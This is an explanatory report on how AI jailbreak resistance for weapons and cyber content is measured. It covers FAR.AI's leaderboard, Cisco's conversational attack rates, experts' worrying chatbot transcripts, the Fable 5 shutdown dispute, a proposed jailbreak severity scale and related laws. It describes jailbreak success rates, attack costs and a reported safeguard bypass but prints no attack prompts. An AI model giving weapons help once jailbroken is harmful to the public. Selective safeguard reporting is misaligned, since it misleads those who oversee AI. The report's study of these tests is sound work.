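Raw counts understate how much experience helped, because the expert-guided set of attacks was half the size of the random set. An expert-guided attack was about 12 times as likely as a random one to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Many of the 385 successful attacks share techniques, so they represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses, and a developer might stop a large number of them with one fix.

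The counts also include explosives and cyberattacks. In the results that FAR.AI used to estimate costs, no attack was universal in biology for any of the four models. The expert-guided attacks had produced ten universal biology jailbreaks against the older Grok 4.3 a few weeks earlier, but they produced none against Grok 4.5. The results for Grok and Gemini are therefore evidence of weak safeguards against chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons content, but the evidence is much less clear for biological weapons content.

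A further test suggests one reason for the difference. Timm and colleagues sent the same requests without any jailbreak and recorded how often each service rejected them before the model began to answer. All four services rejected at least 80% of the biology requests at that stage. Claude Fable 5 also rejected all of the explosives requests, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 rejected none. Google and xAI seem to have added an extra safeguard for biology and to rely on the model's own training for most other subjects. Early rejection can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol rejected very few chemical requests at that stage and still withstood every attack.

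The same test found that getting a harmful answer sometimes took no skill. FAR.AI sent each of the 360 requests ten times and counted a request as missed if the model gave a harmful answer at least once. Grok 4.5 missed 15 requests, including seven technical ones about radiological and nuclear weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each missed one, and Claude Fable 5 missed none.

### How good was the grading?

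Three automated graders judged whether each answer complied with the request, stayed on the subject and contained enough harmful content. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked the graders by labeling 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly marked 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes, but they missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks overall and a third of those in biology.

That makes the biology result less reassuring, because an attack that worked every time could still fail the test. Suppose an attack got harmful answers to all 72 biology requests. If the graders missed a third of those answers, they would count only 48 successes, fewer than the 54 the attack needed.

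The graders' errors can't be spread evenly across attacks. The graders also missed 27% of real jailbreaks in explosives. At that rate, evenly spread errors would have put even a perfect attack below the cutoff, yet many attacks passed. The graders probably make fewer mistakes on the attacks that work best. The lack of universal biology jailbreaks is still evidence of stronger safeguards, but grading errors may have kept some attacks that worked below the cutoff.

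Grading errors are less likely to explain the zeros for Claude and GPT. FAR.AI checked a random sample of 200 answers from two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and found no jailbreaks that the graders had missed. It also ran the attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and again found no universal jailbreaks.

Security experts, not scientists, labeled the answers. They checked whether an answer was specific enough for a specialist to assess, but not whether it was correct. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure accuracy or uplift. They doubt that companies can rely on jailbroken answers being poor, citing research suggesting that advanced models keep their abilities when jailbroken.

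### What the $58 and $14,000 figures mean

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), emphasizes the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it puts at $58 for Grok 4.5 and more than $14,000 for the two strongest models. The full report gives a cost of $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The $58 and $278 figures are averages. FAR.AI divided what it spent on random attacks by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, so $58 for each of 63 implies a total of about $3,700. But an attacker needs only one jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore made another estimate for someone who picks attacks at random, tries each on eight requests, tests the promising ones on about 100 and stops at the first reliable success. Roughly,

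cost ≈ price per request × requests per attack × attacks tried before one works

with an adjustment for attacks that are nearly identical. This gives between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5, depending on the subject, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Both ranges leave out biology.

When no attack works, the formula has no finite answer, so FAR.AI uses the rule of three to set a minimum. None of the 1,000 random attacks worked, so by that rule an attacker should expect to need at least 333 attempts. FAR.AI puts the resulting cost at $14,200 or more, with 95% confidence.

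That minimum is rough and applies only to someone searching through the same kinds of attack. FAR.AI gives the same $14,200 for an attacker who skips the eight-request screening, although skipping it raises the chemical weapons estimate for Grok 4.5 from $102 to $719. The announcement also compares $58, which is an average, with $14,000, which is an estimate for a single attacker. On single-attacker estimates alone, the best-defended models cost at least 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5 in chemistry, and at least 46 times as much as Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those gaps are still large, and the models' ranking stayed the same when FAR.AI varied its assumptions.

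The prices also exclude the time skilled people spent building FAR.AI's software, which the attacker is assumed to have already, and the cost of replacing banned accounts. But they could be too high for an expert. At a hypothetical wage of $200 an hour, the seven hours AISI's expert spent on the newer model would cost $1,400. That was a 2025 model, so the comparison doesn't refute FAR.AI's minimum for Fable 5, but it shows why the price of a random search may differ from that of a skilled attack.

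### A minimum standard without adaptive attacks

FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, in which a person or program observes how a model responds and keeps changing the approach. Timm and colleagues say that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them at this scale would have cost too much. They excluded a method that Davies and others published in 2026, among others. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that his organization deliberately didn't create the hardest possible test.

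The easier test suits FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which requires a model to resist known techniques and easily discovered combinations of them. Other developers already use defenses that can do this, so a company whose model fails can't claim that the problem is unsolvable. FAR.AI says plainly that a model that passes isn't necessarily secure, but a company could easily leave that out of an advertisement.

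Products have also changed since the test. FAR.AI attacked Fable 5 in the week of 13 July, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier in August. When FAR.AI sent the 360 harmful requests without a jailbreak, the service rejected all of them before the model answered. The narrower classifier may be just as hard to get past, but the July result can't show that. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard as new models come out.

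### Where the 88% came from

In July 2026, Cisco, a networking and security company, was reported to have got past the safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Constantin's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) gave success rates of up to 88% in its headline. A reader would naturally take this to mean that one of these chatbots complied with 88% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon.

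The 88% matches a figure that Cisco published in May, but Cisco's figure is the success rate of conversational attacks on a single model. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and also made almost 7,000 attacks in conversations where the attacker could respond to refusals. The success rate in conversations ranged from 7.89% for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite to 88.30% for xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off. The rates for the flagship models of the three companies in the headline story were 16.20% for Claude Opus 4.6, 24.68% for GPT-5.4 and 73.35% for Gemini 3 Pro.

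The rates also combine many kinds of content, including hate speech, profanity and requests about murder. Across all 15 models, attacks about murder succeeded 61% of the time and attacks about bomb threats 4% of the time, so an overall rate is a poor guide to any one subject. Cisco did not try to rank the models on weapons, and most subjects had only about five attacks per model, too few to support such a ranking. Conley and Chang tested the underlying models without the content filters that a finished product may add, so their results can't show how well a company's full set of safeguards works.

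The study's more useful finding is that results depend heavily on how a model is tested. Against GPT-5.4, 2.74% of single prompts succeeded, compared with 24.68% of attacks in conversations, nine times the rate. For Amazon's Nova Lite, the success rate was almost 35 percentage points lower in conversations. Turning on reasoning mode cut the rate for Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%. A company that publishes only a single-prompt result, or tests a different setting from the one its customers use, could therefore give a badly misleading impression with accurate numbers.

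Cisco's rates may also understate the risk in a whole conversation, because they measure success per attack and each conversation contained an average of 4.8 attacks. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the least vulnerable Claude model, 11.16% of attacks succeeded. The share of conversations with at least one success could range from about 11%, if the attacks in each conversation either all succeeded or all failed, to about 54%, if no conversation had more than one success.

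Cisco had earlier tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks carried out over a conversation succeeded between 25.86% and 92.78% of the time, depending on the model, according to Computer Weekly's *Popular LLMs dangerously vulnerable to iterative attacks, says Cisco*. Those models can run without any company's classifiers or account bans, so the results are a poor guide to services like ChatGPT.

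### The experts' transcripts

In April 2026, the New York Times described more than a dozen chatbot conversations that biosecurity experts had shared with it. According to The Star's reprint of the article, *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), an AI company had hired the Stanford microbiologist David Relman to test a chatbot before its release. The chatbot told him how to make a known pathogen resistant to treatment and outlined a plan for releasing it. La Nación's Spanish translation, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, adds that a confidentiality agreement prevented Relman from naming the chatbot. He said the company added some safeguards after his tests, but he considered them insufficient.

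Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, shared conversations with AI products he could name. They include answers from ChatGPT about spreading a biological agent, from Gemini about which pathogens would do the most damage to livestock, and from Claude about making a new toxin.

The companies disputed how much the answers would help. SFist, a San Francisco news site, reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic said the material was already public and wouldn't enable real harm. Diario Financiero's *Cómo ChatGPT, Claude y Gemini entregaron a científicos instrucciones para crear armas* says they replied that the transcripts lacked enough detail to cause harm. It also cites Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, who distinguished plausible-sounding text from what a person would need to act.

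A chatbot can help a user even with public information, by choosing among the facts, putting them in order and pointing out what the user has overlooked. Relman complained that the chatbot had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask. A novice might never have found the same facts or known which ones mattered. The reply that the information was public does have some merit. Anthropic said in 2025 that its stricter safeguards weren't meant to hide single facts that anyone could look up.

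The claim that the answers lacked detail is harder to assess. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices gives it some support, since access to AI didn't clearly help them complete the core tasks. But novices in Zhang's study did much better with AI on biology work at a computer, which is closer than lab work to the planning in several of the transcripts. Relman had good reason to ask the Times not to publish the pathogen's name and other details, but without them the public has to choose between an expert's judgment and a company's. Independent specialists could compare the full transcripts with what a novice can find online and publish only their verdict.

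Even if every transcript is as dangerous as the experts believe, the collection can't show how often the safeguards fail. Experts share the conversations that worry them most, and nobody has published how many others ended in a refusal. The chatbot Relman tested was also unreleased, and its safeguards may have been incomplete. Diario Financiero notes that older versions with weaker safeguards often remain available, so a company can improve its newest model while users still get dangerous answers from an older one.

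### How all of these results can be true

| Tester | Access | Models | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (to December 2025) | Partnerships with companies | Unnamed | One technique that reliably gets forbidden answers | Success on every system, with recorded times from 10 minutes to over seven hours |
| FAR.AI (July 2026) | Public interfaces and fixed attacks | Four current models and three older ones | Harmful answers to at least 75% of requests in one subject | Between 0 and 385 universal jailbreaks per current model in the expert-guided set |
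| Cisco (May 2026) | Models without product filters, attacked in conversations | 15 | A pass-or-fail label for each attack | 7.89% to 88.30% |
| Biosecurity experts (April 2026) | Work for companies and their own tests | ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and one unnamed chatbot | The expert's judgment | More than a dozen worrying conversations |

AISI broke the safeguards of every system it tested, while FAR.AI couldn't break those of two models it tested. AISI's experts could spend hours studying one system and invent a technique for it. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks were fixed in advance and weren't adapted to a model's responses. A safeguard could therefore stop all of them and still be broken by an expert the same day.

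The safeguards may also have improved. The results in AISI's trends report stop in 2025, and Timm and colleagues say that more than a year of repeated testing and repair has made the strongest systems much more robust. The trends report doesn't name its models, and AISI used a different method, so nobody can tell from the two reports how much of the difference comes from better safeguards and how much from easier attacks. Knowing how long AISI's experts need to break Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would help settle this.

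How well safeguards hold up depends about as much on the subject of the questions as on the model. AISI's experts took 30 times as long to get past one system's safeguards for biology as for another kind of request. On one model, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for biology but found one for chemistry for about $100. A company and a critic could therefore disagree about whether the company's "weapons safeguards" are strong because the company is relying on biology results and the critic on explosives results.

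The testers also graded answers differently. An answer that alarmed an expert might not have met FAR.AI's threshold, which was at least half of the harmful content on a checklist for that request. AISI warns in its report that a model's compliance may not indicate risk, because it doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. None of these four sets of results measures how much closer anyone would get to a weapon.

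### The weakest model

Strong safeguards on one model may not protect the public if another model is just as useful and easier to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that an attacker who meets a refusal will probably try elsewhere, so safety depends heavily on which of the capable models within reach have the weakest safeguards. By that reasoning, the zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol reduce the risk of chemical weapons by less than they seem to, because Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were available at the same time.

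The argument has limits, because switching models takes an attacker time, gives another company a chance to notice, and doesn't help if the other model is much less capable. But the advantage of the best-defended models shrinks as other developers catch up. AISI expects it to become increasingly difficult to safeguard every dangerously capable model, because the cost of building one keeps falling. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems are still worthwhile because they delay easy, widespread misuse, which gives governments and others time to prepare.

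## What happened when a government and a developer disagreed about a jailbreak?

In June 2026, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because officials believed that a jailbreak made it dangerous. Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. The dispute concerned help with cyberattacks, not weapons content, but outsiders faced the same problem because both sides relied on tests and reports that very few people could read. A similar dispute about biology would probably be even harder for outsiders to judge, since an expert can test attack code on a spare computer, but nobody can safely test a recipe for a weapon.

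### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, only to selected organizations because it is so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The case for releasing Fable 5 to everyone therefore depended on its safeguards.

Anthropic reported in its launch post of 9 June that an outside bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. It also said that an unnamed partner had sent Fable 5 single harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and that the model had complied with none.

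The post also disclosed that the UK's AISI had "made progress towards" a universal jailbreak in a short test. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CNAS, the system card included more detail. AISI had built a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it within days to longer tasks in which the model works through many steps. This was either a universal jailbreak or close to one, depending on the definition. Under Anthropic's demanding definition, the technique had to let someone use the model "as if its safeguards were not present".

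Outsiders also had trouble checking how capable the model was. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because these depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems. The review called this problem common in the industry and found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about some aspects of its tests.

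### From Amazon's report to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past Fable 5's cyber safeguards within days. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic first. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

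Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials. CNAS writes that researchers at several companies had reportedly jailbroken the model, but Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. So outsiders couldn't tell how many reported jailbreaks the government was acting on.

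Accounts of 12 June conflict too. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and didn't explain the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The requirement covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone that evening.

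The government had never restricted an AI model this way before. It used an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies a single company that it needs a license, so it didn't have to publish its evidence. Export-control experts told Reuters that the rules don't cover remote access to software, which is how most people use AI models, and questioned whether the department had the authority to act.

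By 16 June, talks between the two sides had stalled. On 26 June, the government approved Mythos 5 for some American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic had promised in return to search for security problems and fix them, to work on standards for later models, and to tell the government about malicious use.

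### The government's case

Lutnick wrote in a letter that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation on social media, which Tom's Hardware summarized. He said a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He also said the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

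This argument is stronger than critics of the shutdown tended to acknowledge. Anthropic itself had said Mythos's hacking skills were too dangerous for general release. If only safeguards keep the public from using those skills, a gap that testers find within days is worrying, even if they have used it only for something minor. An administration official told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level, which would explain why jailbreaks of other models hadn't provoked the same response.

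But officials offered these explanations without test results. In July, members of Congress questioned Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau. He replied that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model (S&P Global, 2026). Asked whether his bureau had done that analysis, he said such assessments were the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center. He added that other agencies hadn't reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to.

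Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts. The administration had already blacklisted Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether "objective national security concerns" were behind the controls. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Neither side's word is therefore enough to establish whether the bypass was dangerous.

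### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the night of the shutdown, described a narrow bypass that had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. Anthropic said that other public models could find them too, and that recalling models over such findings would "essentially halt" new releases across the industry.

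Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, added that Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had all found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them. The post also said that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. According to Anthropic, all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

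Anthropic also argued that the bypass had reached only the cyber classifiers' safety margin, which, like the biology classifiers' margin, consisted of probably harmless requests. On this view, Amazon's researchers had got past a safeguard but had obtained only routine defensive work.

The best outside support came from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Anthropic had privately shown her Amazon's report, and she wrote in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. She concluded that the researchers had asked for ordinary defensive help and had needed several manual steps to turn the results into test scripts. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Moussouris acknowledged that her colleagues hadn't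 yet read the report, so their signatures aren't evidence of what Amazon had found.

Anthropic described the flaws as "previously known", but according to her account, only some were in public databases, and Amazon's researchers had planted others in new code. A model might recognize a published flaw from its training data, but it would have to find a planted one by analyzing the code.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's results were unexceptional, but much weaker evidence that the bypass was harmless. If testers ask a jailbroken model only easy questions, weaker models will match its answers whether or not the jailbreak would also have let it answer hard ones. To find out, someone would have to try the technique on flaws that only a Mythos-level model can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post doesn't describe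 such a test.

The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* presents it as ironic that Anthropic had spent months warning about Mythos and now had to argue that existing models could do similar things. The two claims are compatible, since a very capable model can also do easy tasks, but Anthropic had helped create the fear it was now trying to calm.

### Who held the evidence?

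| Disputed statement | Who held the evidence | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|
| Testers spent "thousands of hours" on the safeguards | Anthropic and the testers | The total, and "over 1,000 hours" for the bug bounty |
| Nobody had found a universal jailbreak | Anthropic and the testers | A definition, and a summary of AISI's partial success |
| The bypass threatened national security | The government and Amazon | Officials' statements and press accounts of the letter |
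| Weaker models could do the same | Anthropic for its comparison; Amazon, Anthropic, the government and Moussouris for the report | The names of the models, and Moussouris's description of the report |
| A new classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases | Anthropic | The percentage |
| CAISI considered the safeguards "extraordinarily strong" | CAISI | One sentence from Anthropic |

Amazon could have helped by publishing a redacted report. Its spokesperson said only that governments often ask a large cloud provider for advice on security risks, and that Amazon doesn't share details of those discussions.

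The "thousands of hours" of testing covered work by the US government, AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff, but CyberScoop reported 1,000 hours for internal and external testers together. A breakdown by tester would have prevented this mistake and shown how much of the time came from specialists like AISI's, who made progress quickly, and how much from bounty hunters who found nothing.

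The 99% figure is for a classifier that Anthropic trained after the shutdown to block the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts it tested. To support the figure with 95% confidence, it would need about 300 attempts with no misses, by the rule of three, or about 470 with one miss. A larger sample wouldn't reveal much about other attacks, because the figure covers a single technique that Anthropic already knew about. FAR.AI's July tests, in which none of 1,500 attacks was universal against Fable 5, are better evidence about other attacks. But they took place after the repair, so they can't show whether the government was right to worry in June.

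Anthropic said that its repair, a new classifier, would interrupt harmless coding more often, but did not say how much more. Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that any attempt would only weaken the model for defenders. She seems to have been wrong about the fix and at least partly right about the effect on defenders. In July, she was still complaining about "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders".

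The statement about CAISI is the strangest of the six because both sides were relying on the authority of the same testers. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. But CAISI belongs to the department that had just blocked the model, and Kessler later said the department assesses such risks there.

One possible explanation for the discrepancy is that CAISI tested the old safeguards only after 12 June. Another is that officials thought even very strong safeguards weren't enough for such a capable model. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, which suggests that something had changed. CAISI could have answered most of these questions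 by publishing a single page on what it tested, when, and what it found.

### A scale for jailbreaks

The two sides also had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies that use Mythos for defense. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate ordinary software flaws. In the draft that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return, assessors score a cyber jailbreak on four axes:

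- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Otherwise, assessors can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

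Suppose, in an invented case, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A researcher spends months finding a technique that gets a chatbot to identify serious flaws in online-shop software. The technique saves experts days of work (3), works on several kinds of flaw (2) and succeeds on the first try (4). She tells only the developer, so discoverability is 0 and the total is 9. If someone then posts the technique online, discoverability rises to 4 and the total to 13, although the model hasn't changed. If a free scanner later finds the same flaws, capability gain falls to 0 and the jailbreak becomes CJS-0, no matter how many people know about it.

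Anthropic makes the same point with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that uncovered the flaw before any other tool could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

Work on the scale has made limited progress. According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported in mid-June that Anthropic and the government were working on a deal to develop a framework jointly. The published version is instead an industry proposal on which the government has given feedback, and it is still labeled "early draft". Anthropic has also opened a program for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5.

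Its later statement that it had found no "critical severity jailbreak" in Fable 5.1 may refer to the scale's top level. If so, it would be true even if testers had found a jailbreak one level down, at "High".

### Would the scale have settled the dispute?

The public probably could not assess which side was right, because the two sides disagreed most about capability gain. Anthropic claimed that weaker models could match everything the bypass unlocked, which would make the capability gain score zero and the finding CJS-0. The government feared that the bypass gave access to Mythos's special abilities, which would make the score high. The evidence for deciding between these scores was in a private report and in tests that Anthropic ran itself.

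The rule about zero also makes small disagreements matter a lot. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether the Amazon bypass's capability gain was 0 or 1. Suppose both gave it 2 for breadth, 2 for ease of weaponization and 4 for discoverability, since the press had described the technique within days. A capability gain of 1 would bring the total to 9, the same as for the researcher's secret and much more powerful technique in the invented case, while a gain of 0 would make the bypass CJS-0.

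The draft also doesn't specify who scores the jailbreaks. If developers score jailbreaks of their own models, they will have an interest in finding zero capability gain.

Still, an agreed scale would have helped narrow the argument. On 12 June, the two sides were arguing about whether Fable 5 had a dangerous jailbreak. Under the scale, they would have had to ask whether other models could do the same things. A neutral tester could have begun to answer that within days by giving those models the same tasks.

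CNAS proposes a similar process. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on models from across the industry and rate their severity before the government chose a response. The ratings would use different axes from Anthropic's, including depth, which is whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks the model carries out on its own. That distinction matters for AISI's partial success with Fable 5, and Anthropic's scale doesn't score it separately. CNAS would also let the two agencies authorize public disclosure where that was safe, but it doesn't say how much they should publish.

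Neither proposal would be easy to apply to biological weapons. Anthropic's draft covers only cyberattacks, and its most important score would be much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic could compare eight models on one exploit in less than three weeks, whereas the laboratory trial with novices took more than a year and had no clear result.

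## Who answers for a developer's own jailbreak results?

Most of the figures in the Fable 5 dispute came from Anthropic's own tests. If its 99% figure for the repaired classifier were wrong, it isn't clear who would find out, or what would happen to Anthropic if they did.

For most published figures about safeguards, the developer usually decides what counts as a serious jailbreak, runs the test or pays someone else to, and chooses which results to publish. It can also expect more customers and less trouble from governments if the results are good. Any one of these would be fairly normal on its own. Carmakers, for example, test their own brakes. Together they create an accountability gap, because the public relies on the results but nobody independent has to check them.

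Hiring outside testers makes a developer's jailbreak results only partly independent. OpenAI hired four firms to attack Astra, but it also wrote the criteria for a serious jailbreak and summarized what the firms found. If one of the firms considered those criteria too demanding, readers of the system card wouldn't know.

### Lies, selective reporting and honest mistakes

Suppose a developer announces that its testers found no universal jailbreak for weapons content. A month later, a researcher shows that one simple technique gets answers to most questions about chemical weapons. The company may have known about the technique and lied. The company may have left the technique out because it worked on 70% of the questions and the company's definition of "universal" required 75%. Or its graders may have marked the dangerous answers as harmless, which happens easily. FAR.AI had no reason to hide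 jailbreaks, yet its automated graders missed almost a quarter of the real ones.

The announcement reads the same in all three cases. To tell them apart, someone would need the test logs, the grading rules and probably the staff emails about what to publish.

Selective reporting is harder to police than lying because a company can do it with accurate numbers. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) rated 18 models on 1,188 questions from 19 public safety tests, some of them about weapons. Each model received every question in four variations and in one simulated work setting. Scores fell by 14 to 37 points when only a model's worst result on each question was counted instead of the average. A developer could publish only the average, which would be accurate but would not show this drop.

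The lower score isn't necessarily the more accurate one, though. If a model answers safely 90% of the time and each version of a question is an independent try, it will answer all five versions safely only 0.9^5, or 59%, of the time. The score drops 31 points even though the model has no special weakness. But an attacker can reword a question as often as they like, so for weapons the worst result is probably more relevant.

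Emmerson and colleagues also asked 21 people to explore their dashboard. Twenty said they understood what the scores represented, but only ten said they understood what the scores did not represent. The sample was small and the answers self-reported, but they suggest that readers may not notice what a selective figure leaves out.

### California's ban on misleading statements

The most relevant rule in force is in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53. It bars developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations from making "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The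 rule seems to cover claims about how well a biology classifier resists attack. It isn't limited to formal reports, so it should also cover blog posts and interviews.

SB 53 clearly prohibits the lie in the invented case. It may also prohibit the selective version, because a true statement can be misleading. The law exempts a statement the company made in good faith if it was also "reasonable under the circumstances". A developer has to meet both conditions, so sincere belief in a careless test might not be enough. But SB 53 doesn't define a reasonable test of a safeguard, so a court would have to decide what counts as one.

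The law excludes information that people can already find in similar form outside foundation models (general-purpose models such as the ones behind chatbots). So a developer can't defend a dangerous answer by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives it too, although it could under Anthropic's definition of significant uplift.

SB 53 does much less to make companies run good tests. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including their approach to using outside assessors. But the law doesn't specify a minimum number of testing hours, the type of attacker to test against or the level of resistance required. For each new or substantially modified model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved".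 A company could apparently meet that last requirement by reporting that no outsiders were involved.

Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. SB 53 doesn't require them to send the full version to the state, though an investigator could presumably get it later. Large developers must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company, but those summaries wouldn't necessarily cover the safeguards on a public chatbot.

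A developer must also report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days, but a weapons incident counts only once the risk has caused harm. The duty therefore doesn't seem to apply if a tester finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons that nobody has yet used.

An analysis prepared for the California Legislature shows that lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. They added the good-faith exemption, limited some types of incident to cases of actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A company with annual revenue of $5 billion takes in $1 million in less than two hours, so damage to its reputation might matter more than the fine.

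A reader commenting on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* raised a different worry, that a ban on misleading statements gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Large developers have to publish the summaries, but they can keep them vague. They can replace a claim that someone could check against the records, such as "no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours," with one that is very hard to prove false, such as "our testing was rigorous." The ban may therefore discourage companies from publishing the figures that readers need, unless lawmakers also require specific figures.

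### What the other laws add

The European Union goes further on testing. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, or red-teaming. Emmerson and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't specify which technical tests would give meaningful evidence. A voluntary Code of Practice adds some detail. Companies that sign it report on each model's risks to the EU's AI Office and, with some exceptions, bring in independent evaluators. They publish summaries only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risks.

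The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information. These powers are much stronger than California's, but the evidence goes to officials, so the public may learn little more about a safeguard than before.

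New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), New York and Illinois use the same core template as California. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the California, New York and EU approach as generally requiring developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them.

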